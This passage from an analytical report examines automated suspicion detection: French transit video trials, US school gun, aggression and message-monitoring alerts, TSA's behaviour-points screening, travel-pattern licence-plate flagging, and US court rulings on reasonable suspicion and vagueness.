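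The committee had wanted staff to test the detectors by leaving a bag on a platform or walking into a closed area. TfL's team had done this routinely in London but mixed the staged incidents into its totals. A better record would show separately how many incidents were staged and how many of those were detected. Staged tests have limits, because an actor who falls on cue in an empty station may be much easier to detect than a passenger who collapses in a crowd.

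### Seated people counted as objects

The French software for detecting abandoned objects sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still for objects. The Comité d'évaluation mentions homeless people in particular, and considers this error more serious than confusing an object with a bench. In London, rough sleepers and people begging at the station entrances set off several alerts for a person on the floor. TfL presents these alerts as a chance to offer care and assistance.

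A rule about staying still or lying on the floor will apply most often to people who have nowhere else to sit or sleep, even though neither list mentions homelessness and nobody had to decide that homeless people look suspicious. Time limits like TfL's may have the same effect. Replacing "suspicious" with a measurable event removes the annotator's opinion of the person, but it does not ensure that everyone is equally likely to trigger an alert. An operator could check this by sampling the alerts and recording who was in them, much as an auditor would for race.

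The consequences would depend on what staff did next. The committee notes that SNCF's software did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered an alert, so operators had to find the supposed object themselves. RATP's staff would have liked a marker on the screen, but SNCF preferred not to have one so that its operators would form their own view. A marker would save time, but a box labelled "abandoned object" around a seated man could influence the operator checking the software.

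### What the users and the Senate concluded

RATP and SNCF staff found the French system easy to use, and nearly all wanted to keep it. In an internal SNCF survey, five of six video operators wanted the tests to continue. One operator told the Comité d'évaluation that false alarms did not bother him because he could always see what had caused them. The police were more reserved. One officer thought the software was perhaps the future, but not the present. In Cannes, officers who had doubted its value after the festival were satisfied by the end of the year.

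The operators' support deserves some weight, because they know best whether an alert wastes their time. It is weaker evidence that the system prevents harm, because SNCF's operators had all volunteered and a person can like a tool without knowing what it misses.

The staff also asked for more events. An RATP employee wanted the software to identify unlicensed street sellers, and others at RATP suggested fights. SNCF's operators proposed violent acts and damage to property. These additions would bring back categories like the ones MediaEval's organisers kept redefining. A fight is harder to define than a line on a platform, and a picture doesn't show whether a seller has a licence.

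The fixed list of events also made it harder for the police to use the software on an unexpected problem. During the Games, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. The police did not yet know the cause and considered using the software to detect anyone who approached. The law did not clearly cover this use, and authorisation would have taken too long, so an officer watched the recordings instead and identified the animal.

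The experiment cost about €0.9 million. In *Rapport d'information*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) concluded that the results were too limited and incomplete to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it. They favoured extending the experiment with changes, partly because all four users wanted to continue and partly because the evaluation had found no violation of civil liberties in the system's design or use. Their conclusion fits the evidence on detection. For intrusions and abandoned objects, though, correct alerts already far outnumbered relevant ones in the French figures, and a longer trial with the same settings would probably produce the same result.

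The legal authority for the experiment expired on 31 March 2025, and only a new law could renew it. According to Riotton (2025), in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux*, a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics would revive it until 31 December 2027. By 9 December 2025, the Senate had passed the bill and the National Assembly was examining it. Riotton suggested the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 as one occasion to test the software. Operators may use the software in late 2026 only if Parliament enacted the provision. Even then, the authorisation would expire more than two years before the Games, due in February 2030.

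## Alarms for weapons, aggression and threatening messages in schools

In the French trial, authorised staff had to check every alert before anyone acted on it. American schools that buy threat-detection software also rely on people to check its alerts, but a mistake can bring armed police to a student within minutes. Three common products detect different things.

| Product | What sets off an alert | What the recipient still has to judge |
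|---|---|---|
| Gun detection on security cameras | An object that looks like a firearm | Whether it is a gun and whether anyone is in danger |
| Aggression detection on microphones | A rough, strained, fairly high-pitched sound | Whether the person is angry, frightened, excited or ill |
| Monitoring of school accounts | Words or images in messages and files | Whether the student meant it |

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

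On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. He told The Baltimore Banner that they found only the bag.

Gun-detection software from Omnilert had flagged an object in his hand. The software searches pictures from more than 7,000 of the school district's cameras. When the software's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the alert before forwarding it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Schools can choose to check alerts themselves instead (Education Week, 2025).

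In Baltimore County, the district's safety office then decides whether to call the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
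| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived |

Officers still came because the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the case, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. On a phone, someone doing this could easily miss the separate cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after trying to contact the safety staff and talking to the police.

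Principals were supposed to receive these alerts for awareness only and take any concerns to the safety office. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had been trained before the system went live, because the district had no attendance logs.

The description of the danger also changed between the alert and the police response. The district stresses that all alerts concern objects, not individuals, but the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Nobody in the official timeline had judged Allen's behaviour suspicious, and the three people responsible for checking the picture had found no threat. Officers second-guessed the alert on camera, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, but they had already drawn their guns.

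Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert expressed regret. A spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general put more weight on the position and angle of Allen's hand. Omnilert has also maintained that the system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. By that standard, an alert about a crisp packet is a success if someone thought the packet might be a gun.

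In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. Their complaint alleges that the district used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). It also alleges that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives.

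According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false positives.

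According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood object a 90% probability of being a firearm. Anyone who saw that score without knowing how rarely alerts had justified calling the police would have greatly overestimated the danger.

The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it analyzes moving objects and not race or gender. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because a detector with no category for race could still make more mistakes about some people, for example if the contrast between a hand and an object affects its score. Testing for this would require comparing false alarms across groups. Allen is Black, and his grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white, which can't be determined from how the software works.

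### Guns without threats and threats without guns

Even a perfect gun detector would not reliably detect threats. A police officer assigned to a school may carry a gun all day, and a replica may be a theatre prop. At a Christmas market, the Cannes software identified a blunt prize from a stall as a weapon. In each case the image could match the category although nobody was in danger. A student can also threaten someone with a knife, a fist or a written message, which a gun detector isn't meant to find.

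The software can only find guns that a camera can see. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's system, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that the system missed the handgun before the shooting began. According to Matthews, the student also accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how distance, lighting and camera placement limit detection. These allegations have not been proven in court.

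The label "gun" is nevertheless easier to check than "aggression" or "threatening message". The three reviewers at Kenwood took about two minutes to decide, and another person could check their decision by looking at the same picture.

### Microphones for detecting aggression

ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019) investigated aggression-detection software made by the Dutch company Sound Intelligence. Hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons worldwide used it. ProPublica paid the American company Louroe about $1,000 for a microphone with the software and tested it with students at two high schools.

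Sound Intelligence trained the software on short sound clips it had labelled "aggressive" or "non-aggressive". Kao and Gillum explain in *Methodology* that the software measures qualities such as pitch and roughness dozens of times a second and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when the score stays above a chosen threshold for long enough. It ignores words, and it ignores volume because that depends on how close the speaker is to the microphone.

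The alarm on the screen read "StressedVoice detected", a narrower claim than aggression. A person's voice can be strained because they are attacking someone, because someone is attacking them or because they have a cold. One school installer knew of only one time the detector had gone off, when a child screamed because a classmate had bitten them. An adult probably needed to know about the bite, even though the detector had picked up the victim's voice.

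ProPublica recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 during about two hours of group activities, such as the drawing game Pictionary. The reporters saw no real or simulated aggression, but the detector went off 565 times, or nearly five times a minute. Shouts and screams caused 402 of these alarms, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42.

The reporters also asked pairs of students to scream, sing, and act out scenes of anger and fear, and recorded them. Human annotators then decided which screams and shouts sounded convincingly aggressive.

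| Sound in the pair tests | Number of clips | Set off the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 (46%) |
| Non-aggressive scream or shout | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| Cough | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 (30%) |
| Singing | 16 | 3 (19%) |

The detector missed more than half of the aggressive screams and shouts and reacted to a third of the others. With so few clips, the 12-point difference in how often it reacted could be due to chance. The screams were also acted, so a real fight might produce different results. But the laughter and coughs were spontaneous, so the false alarms they triggered are harder to dismiss.

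Ordinary speech set off the detector 27 times in the pair tests, and the speaker was a girl every time. Two girls triggered it regularly. Women's voices tend to be higher than men's, so a proxy based partly on pitch can produce more false alarms about girls even if nobody labelled a girl's voice "aggressive" because of her sex.

Very high-pitched shrieks often produced no alarm. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device might not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks might resemble the baby cries in its training data, which the company had labelled non-aggressive. That label is reasonable for crying babies, but it may also have caused the software to miss screaming teenagers.

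The company's chief executive, Derek van der Vorst, said he "guarantees 100%" that the system will sometimes misinterpret innocent behaviour. He was more concerned about missing signs of violence and described the detector as an early warning system. He questioned some of the missed screams because very loud sounds can overwhelm a microphone, but the detector still missed many screams when ProPublica repeated the test in a larger room. He also said that Louroe's microphones made up only 10% of sales and that the other 90%, on Axis cameras, ran newer versions of the software. The test therefore does not show how the most widely sold version performed.

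Customers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for the score or the time it had to last, but this does not change which sounds get high scores. If a cough scores higher than an angry man's shouting, any threshold low enough to detect the shouting will also flag the cough. The Valley Hospital in New Jersey encountered this problem during a three-year pilot. Loud patients and slamming cash registers had set off the detector, so the hospital made it less sensitive. The detector then missed a man who was screaming and pounding on a desk, and the situation escalated until six security officers responded.

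Other customers were more satisfied. A Florida hospital said the software had alerted security before staff could press a panic button. The security director of a South Carolina school district said the software had picked up aggression, although students loudly wishing their friends a happy birthday had also set it off. A few seconds' warning could matter in a fight. Even a reliable version would miss anger that people express quietly, which the audiologist Shae Morgan calls "cold anger".

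Sound Intelligence had tested an early model with microphones in 11 places in a pub district of the Dutch city of Groningen. A company researcher and colleagues compared the results with police reports. A strained voice may be a better sign of trouble outside a bar at night than in a school canteen. When ProPublica asked whether any training data came from schools, van der Vorst did not answer directly.

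Such products are still on sale. B&H advertises the *Louroe LE-802 Intelligent Audio Analytics System with Aggression Detector* as detecting aggression, anger or fear "automatically and objectively". Avigilon, a security company, markets a sensor to schools that "recognizes elevated noise or aggression". Because of the word "or", a sensor that detects only noise, such as cheering in a canteen, would fit this description.

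No one appears to have independently retested aggression detection in schools since ProPublica's test. An analysis in Tech Policy Press uses records obtained from a three-year pilot of Avigilon's type of sensor in four Minneapolis schools, but the pilot was about vaping.

### Jokes, homework and private messages

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Unlike the microphone's software, these programs process students' words, but even the exact words may not show whether a student was joking. Alerts may go to the police as well as the school. The companies keep most information about false alerts private, so outsiders rarely learn how often they occur unless a school keeps its own records.

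*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

Some of these alerts may have correctly detected the words but been of no use to the school. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Similarly, French software detected real objects in a station but reported them as abandoned when they were cleaning equipment.

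Other alerts mislabeled the material, and students could face consequences before anyone had checked. Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class as possible nudity and deleted them from the students' school accounts before the principal's office called the students in. Students who had kept copies could show that the alert was wrong, but any without copies would have lost both their work and that proof. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

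About a third of the Lawrence alerts were not dismissed as non-issues, while Paris transit staff considered 1% or less of theirs relevant. Officials said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If it got help to even a few students who would otherwise have missed it, that is a large benefit. But the Associated Press article does not describe any of the cases or report how many of the students would have come to an adult's attention anyway.

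Figures from Polk County, Florida, are just as hard to interpret, because they show how strongly adults responded to alerts but not whether the children were better off afterwards. Officers there said nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been close to suicide, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the civil rights group Southern Poverty Law Center, warns that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging.

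#### An arrest and a deleted joke

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", though she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans that day. An alert from Gaggle, the software that monitored the school's accounts, led to her arrest before the morning was over.

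According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not talk to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the comment "wrong" and "stupid" but said the rest of the chat showed it was not a threat.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the software was meant to find early warning signs before a problem reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment," he told Lurye. But Gaggle does not control what a school does with an alert. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring people to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. Such a law discourages staff from first checking whether a message was a joke.

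*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student at Marana High School in Arizona who was drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. His mother had suggested that he ask about it politely. He first typed and deleted several jokes, including one about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade, which he read aloud to her. He never sent or saved it. The school heard this context within an hour but still punished him.

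The monitoring software captured the joke, and the principal phoned his mother. The school suspended him even though she explained that he had been joking and he had no disciplinary record. The district warns students that it scans email for "objectionable content", a category far wider than threats. Dunn argues that the student showed the self-restraint schools should want when he thought about his words and deleted them. The family's lawsuit is before a state trial court. Dunn thinks the student's case is probably strong because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have very limited authority to punish off-campus speech.

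#### What the courts have decided in Lawrence

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, claiming that its monitoring violated their rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches. The district then told the court that it had stopped using Gaggle. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the district did not mention that it had switched to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of surveillance.

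In 2026 a federal judge let both constitutional claims against the district continue but removed the school board and two administrators as defendants (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). The judge also found that the district had violated the state's open-records law by failing to answer students' requests about the switch. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The records ruling helps outsiders examine the software but does not decide whether the monitoring is lawful. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

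### How the judgement passes to the recipient

Companies have a good reason to set these categories broadly. If a detector misses a shooter or a suicidal child, someone may die, whereas a needless alert may take a reviewer only a minute to check. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a needless alert should forward anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being real. A reviewer who forwards an alert on that basis is asking someone else to look, but a recipient who doesn't know the threshold may think the reviewer has found a threat.

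The right threshold also depends on what the recipient will do with an alert. Suppose that missing a dangerous student is 1,000 times as bad as a needless talk with a counsellor, and that a needless arrest is 100 times as bad as that talk. A talk is then justified if the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%, while an arrest requires more than about 9%. A broad category could work well if every alert led to a talk, but it does much more damage when alerts go straight to the police.

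Context can reduce the uncertainty between those two thresholds, but the person who has it often does not receive the alert. The Tennessee girl's friends knew what she was replying to, and a teacher in the canteen can see the pizza. The safety officials at Kenwood had already reviewed the picture and cancelled the alert, but the principal acted without knowing this.

Sending an alert to more people does not necessarily solve this problem. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of calling for help over a false alert, the chance that at least one would do so is

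1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

Sending alerts to several people may be better than sending them to one, because they are less likely to all overlook a real gun. But each recipient needs to know who has the authority to decide and whether that person has already decided. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. Stamping "cancelled" across the picture itself would also help, because zooming in could not hide it.

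## How officials and courts have defined suspicion, from checklists to travel patterns

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, began testing a points system for judging suspicion in 2003. The programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), gave officers a list of behaviours, points for each one and a total at which they had to act. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were using SPOT at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million on it.

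### Points for nervous passengers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the procedure in *Aviation Security* (2013). Two officers watched the queue and chatted briefly with passengers, looking for signs of stress, fear or deception that were unusual for that checkpoint. TSA said an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. Anyone whose points reached a first threshold got a search and a casual conversation. If the total reached a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

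TSA wanted to find people with "mal-intent", or intent to do harm, and used visible stress as a proxy for it. But people who are late, ill or afraid of flying also look stressed. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies of deception and found that people who judge by behaviour alone detect it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If an officer correctly classifies 54% of dangerous passengers and 54% of harmless ones, the odds that a flagged passenger is dangerous are 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, times the odds for passengers overall. If one passenger in a million planned an attack, the chance that a flagged passenger planned one would be about 1.2 in a million.

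Lying in an experiment differs from carrying a bomb, so the figure for airports could be higher or lower. GAO found little research on whether behaviour reveals what someone intends to do. In one small study of real passengers in a similar programme abroad, those whom officers chose for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than those chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes, and the researchers concluded that it came more from profiling than from behaviour.

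#### The agency's evidence

TSA's main defence was a validation study that its parent department, Homeland Security, published in 2011. The study compared passengers selected by SPOT with passengers selected at random at 43 airports. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure of risk.

"High-risk" meant that a passenger had fraudulent documents, carried a serious prohibited or illegal item, or was arrested. None of these outcomes shows that someone intended to attack an aircraft. Most arrests that followed SPOT referrals were for other reasons, such as an outstanding warrant or public drunkenness.

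The comparison also favoured SPOT. Both groups needed the same number of points before officers called the police, and only passengers who met the police could be arrested. But passengers selected by SPOT had already reached the first threshold, while those selected at random started with few points or none. If the thresholds were four and six points, for example, a SPOT passenger needed two more points and a random passenger might need six. The officers also knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the random group less carefully.

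Homeland Security concluded that the study's limitations were minimal. GAO disagreed, concluding that the study could not show whether the indicators worked.

#### Whether officers applied the list alike

Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could differ in how they interpreted certain behaviours. GAO then compared two years of records for 2,199 officers at 49 airports and found that referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked. At least 76 officers took part in no referrals. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than any other factor GAO tested.

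TSA officials replied that airports differ in their passengers and airlines, and in how readily the police respond. The objection is reasonable because referral rates don't measure agreement. Officers with the same standards could refer different numbers of passengers if they watched different queues. Identical rates wouldn't show agreement either, since the officers could be choosing entirely different passengers. To calculate a kappa, TSA needed several officers to judge the same passengers. It had not done this by 2013, ten years after testing began, though it planned a study for 2014.

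TSA agreed that some indicators were subjective and set out to revise them. But Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding until it had better evidence, partly because the department disputed GAO's analysis of the indicators.

In *Aviation Security* (2017), GAO reported that TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 indicators on the revised list. GAO defined valid evidence as original research that met accepted standards and applied to the specific indicator. Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* reports that GAO accepted three of the 178 documents TSA had cited, and that the indicators included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. In a separate review, GAO noted that TSA still had no data on whether the programme was effective.

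### A category with no outcome to measure

SPOT's designers could record whether an officer found a weapon or a forged passport. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of Homeland Security, asked technology companies for a system to predict an outcome that is much harder to record.

ICE wanted software to search social media and other sources and estimate how likely a visa applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society", a phrase from an executive order President Trump had signed that January. The software was also supposed to assess whether applicants intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. ICE expected at least 10,000 investigative leads a year. Such a quota sets the number of people flagged regardless of how many are dangerous.

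In November 2017, 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to the department to object, arguing that no computational method could reliably or objectively assess these traits. Nobody had defined the traits, so developers would have to use proxies. They might use income to measure a person's contribution, or treat a Facebook post critical of American foreign policy as a sign of a threat. The experts also warned that real cases of terrorism were too rare to support accurate predictions.

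Whether someone later commits a terrorist act is a factual question, so a developer could in principle label past applicants correctly and still have too few examples. More data would not solve the problem with "positively contributing", because someone labeling past immigrants would have to decide whether a nurse contributes more than a banker and whether a stay-at-home parent contributes at all. A model trained on those labels would only reproduce the labeler's opinions.

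ICE dropped the predictive software in May 2018 and decided to pay people to do the monitoring instead. According to the Washington Post, officials had found no ready-made software that met their standard. The reason was technical and did not settle the experts' objection to the category itself. Human reviewers given the same phrase would also have to invent a meaning for it, although each could explain a particular decision.

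### Suspicious journeys

Police in the United States and Britain now use software that looks for suspicious patterns in where people drive. The software uses factual records from roadside cameras, which log the number plate, time and place of each passing car. Police have long used these records to find stolen cars, which Greenwood (2026) counts as a legitimate use in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*. The newer software also suggests cars that police were not already looking for.

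In the largest known example, the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country (Tau and Burke, 2025, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*). An algorithm picks out cars by their origin, destination and route (Associated Press, *Takeaways from AP report on how Border Patrol monitors US drivers*). The system also considers how often drivers approach the border and how quickly they return home (San Antonio Observer, *Border Patrol's Roadway Surveillance Flags Ordinary Trips As 'Suspicious' And Triggers Detentions*). The programme began as a way to catch smugglers near the border but now covers traffic around cities as far away as Chicago and Detroit.

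Flock Safety sells license plate readers and software to American police forces. In July 2025 it advertised alerts about suspicious movement patterns and a way to find cars that often travel together (Stanley, 2026, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group). A later Flock tool lets police search for people by their movements without a plate number, a name or a crime (Constantin, 2026, *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*).

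The British tool, "find and profile", has a narrower target. Wilding and Hymas report in *Police given AI tech to track 'suspicious' car journeys* that it uses machine learning to find vehicles linked to "county lines" gangs, which move drugs across the road network. Three of the nine regional organised crime units in England and Wales have it. The police describe it as a small trial on a small subset of the data, but in their own documents they mention plans for a national rollout and possible uses against other types of crime.

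These public accounts do not give the number of trips, the length of stay or the route that makes a journey suspicious, so a driver cannot know how to avoid suspicion and a researcher cannot test the rule on other drivers. A system trained on known smugglers' journeys would learn mainly from smugglers the police had caught, so it might miss those who travel differently.

#### What the stops find

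The pattern sometimes leads police to a real offender. Slashdot's *AI Watches Millions of Cars and Tells Cops* summarises a Forbes report on David Zayas, whose car police software flagged in a search of 1.6 billion plate records from New York State. Officers stopped him in 2022 and found crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000 in cash, and he pleaded guilty to a drug charge. The other drivers in this table, whose cases Stanley describes, were not smuggling anything.

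| Journey | What the driver was doing |
|---|---|
| Nine trips from Massachusetts to New York, with short stays | Trafficking drugs |
| Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, and back the next day | Travelling for work as a seller of oilfield supplies |
| South Carolina to within about 100 miles of the Mexican border | Working for a small furniture-moving company |
| Oregon, Texas and Louisiana, then towards Florida | Taking a road trip between jobs |

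Drug couriers are likely to make short visits to distant towns, but so are sales representatives. Their trips differ in purpose, which a plate reader does not record. The software can only establish that a trip is unusual or that it resembles those of known smugglers.

Judging how much the pattern adds requires knowing how many flagged drivers had committed a crime. Neither the Border Patrol nor Flock appears to have published such a figure, and the statements that British police chiefs and the Home Office gave to Wilding and Hymas don't include one. The closest available evidence is a remark attributed to a Texas sheriff's deputy. According to a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), he said "nine times out of ten, this is what happens" after a fruitless search.

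Even if that was accurate, whether a success rate of one in ten is good depends on how many cars on the same road carried drugs. The deputy's searches would have been ten times as productive as random ones if one car in a hundred did, but no better than random if one in ten did. The SPOT study, despite its faults, tried to make this comparison. A police force could make it more fairly by having officers search cars without knowing which ones the software had chosen. Searching random drivers would be unlawful in most circumstances, so the force might have to run the test where the law already allows routine inspections, such as at border crossings.

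### What counts as reasonable suspicion

American courts have used the word "suspicion" for decades without listing what counts as suspicious. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court reviewed a stop by Martin McFadden, a detective who had watched two men in Cleveland. They took turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all, and conferred after each trip. McFadden thought they were planning a robbery. He stopped them, patted down their clothes and found two guns.

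The Court upheld the search eight to one. It ruled that an officer needs "specific and articulable facts" that would make the intrusion seem reasonable to a careful person, and that a hunch is not enough. Walking past a shop and looking in the window are innocent acts, but the two men had done this a dozen times between them and kept conferring, which the Court found justified further investigation.

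In *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), the Court wrote that this standard, now called reasonable suspicion, cannot be defined precisely. Judges consider all the circumstances of each stop, and an appeals court can decide for itself whether the facts were sufficient. Past decisions serve as worked examples, rather like MediaEval's list of borderline cases of violence.

This openness lets officials treat ordinary behavior as suspicious. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Court allowed agents to rely partly on traits from a profile of drug couriers, such as paying for tickets in cash and visiting Miami briefly. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, pointing out that such profiles could adapt to almost anyone. In earlier cases, agents had found it suspicious when passengers got off the plane first, last or in the middle.

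#### A loitering law without guidelines

The Court has been much less tolerant of vagueness in laws that define crimes. A 1992 Chicago ordinance required police who saw a group "loitering" to order it to move on if they reasonably believed that someone in the group belonged to a street gang. It defined loitering as staying in one place "with no apparent purpose". Anyone who disobeyed the order committed an offence. In three years the police gave about 89,000 orders and made more than 42,000 arrests.

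In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Court struck down the ordinance by six votes to three. Under the vagueness doctrine, a criminal law must tell ordinary people what it forbids and give the police enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Justice John Paul Stevens imagined a gang member and his father standing near Wrigley Field, either to rob a fan or to see the baseball player Sammy Sosa. If an officer could not tell why they were there, the ordinance required her to order them to leave, whatever their purpose.

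Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that keeping the peace has always required discretion, and that the ruling abandoned residents who were afraid to leave their homes because of gangs. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, suggested that the city could limit the offence to loitering with particular purposes, such as controlling a territory or concealing illegal activity. Chicago adopted a new ordinance along those lines in 2000.

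A timer like the one Transport for London used for loitering would solve part of the problem in *Morales*, because it gives everyone the same notice, but it ignores a person's purpose. Flock's customers have returned to the broader term "loitering". Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reports on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to retrieve footage of people on foot and in cars. Those searches did not make anyone a criminal, so the vagueness doctrine might not apply to them.

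The same distinction explains why the courts accept an undefined "reasonable suspicion" but rejected an undefined "loitering". The ordinance told the public what they must not do, whereas reasonable suspicion limits what the police may do, and an officer who relies on it can be required to justify the decision afterwards.

### What stated reasons add to a score

If McFadden had told the court only that a program had given Terry a suspicion score of 0.87, the judges could not have decided whether the underlying facts justified a search. They could have asked how often people with that score were armed, but the answer would have described a group, and the defence would still have had nothing specific about Terry to dispute.

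Stating the facts behind a suspicion can also give an innocent person a chance to answer them. Grace Knowles, the road-tripper in the table, told Stanley that an officer stopped her in 2025 as she drove from New Orleans towards Florida. He first said she had stayed too long in the left lane. Later he said that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had thought she was lying about New Orleans because the system had no record of her car there. He relaxed after she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum in the city.

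A missing camera record had counted against her, and she could correct it only because the officer asked for proof. Stanley describes the stop as prompted by AI, but her account does not show whether software flagged her or the officer drew his own conclusion from a map of her journeys.

Software could also supply facts. If an alert listed nine trips, their dates and the length of each stay, a judge could assess them and the driver could explain them. The list would have to contain the facts that produced the flag. A language model asked to justify an alert afterwards might describe the evidence to suit the verdict, as GPT-4 did with the doorbell clip.

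A score is easier to test than an officer's explanation. Developers can run the same program on thousands of cases and compare its errors between groups, while an officer can give a persuasive reason for every stop and still be wrong about most of them. A police force that used software could therefore be required to supply both the facts of the individual case and the program's error rate across all cases.

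### When the stated reason is false

The rule that officers must give reasons for a stop works only if they give the real ones. The Associated Press found that officers often told drivers flagged by the Border Patrol that they had been stopped for speeding or failing to signal. Police call these "whisper stops" or "intel stops", according to Stanley. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's motive. Since most people break some traffic rule on a long drive, a judge may never examine the travel pattern that led to the stop.

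In March 2022 a deputy in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, saying he had drifted out of his lane. Reason magazine reports that Schott's dashboard camera showed he had never left it. When Schott refused a search, the deputy called for a police dog. Body-camera footage shows the handler gesturing upwards before the dog jumped up at the truck, which the officer recorded as a positive alert. Officers searched the truck for about 40 minutes and found nothing.

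The actual reason for the stop was Schott's journey. Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025) explains that the deputy had received information about Schott through a WhatsApp group where state and federal officers discussed vehicles. The deputy testified that federal agents "watch travel patterns on the highway".

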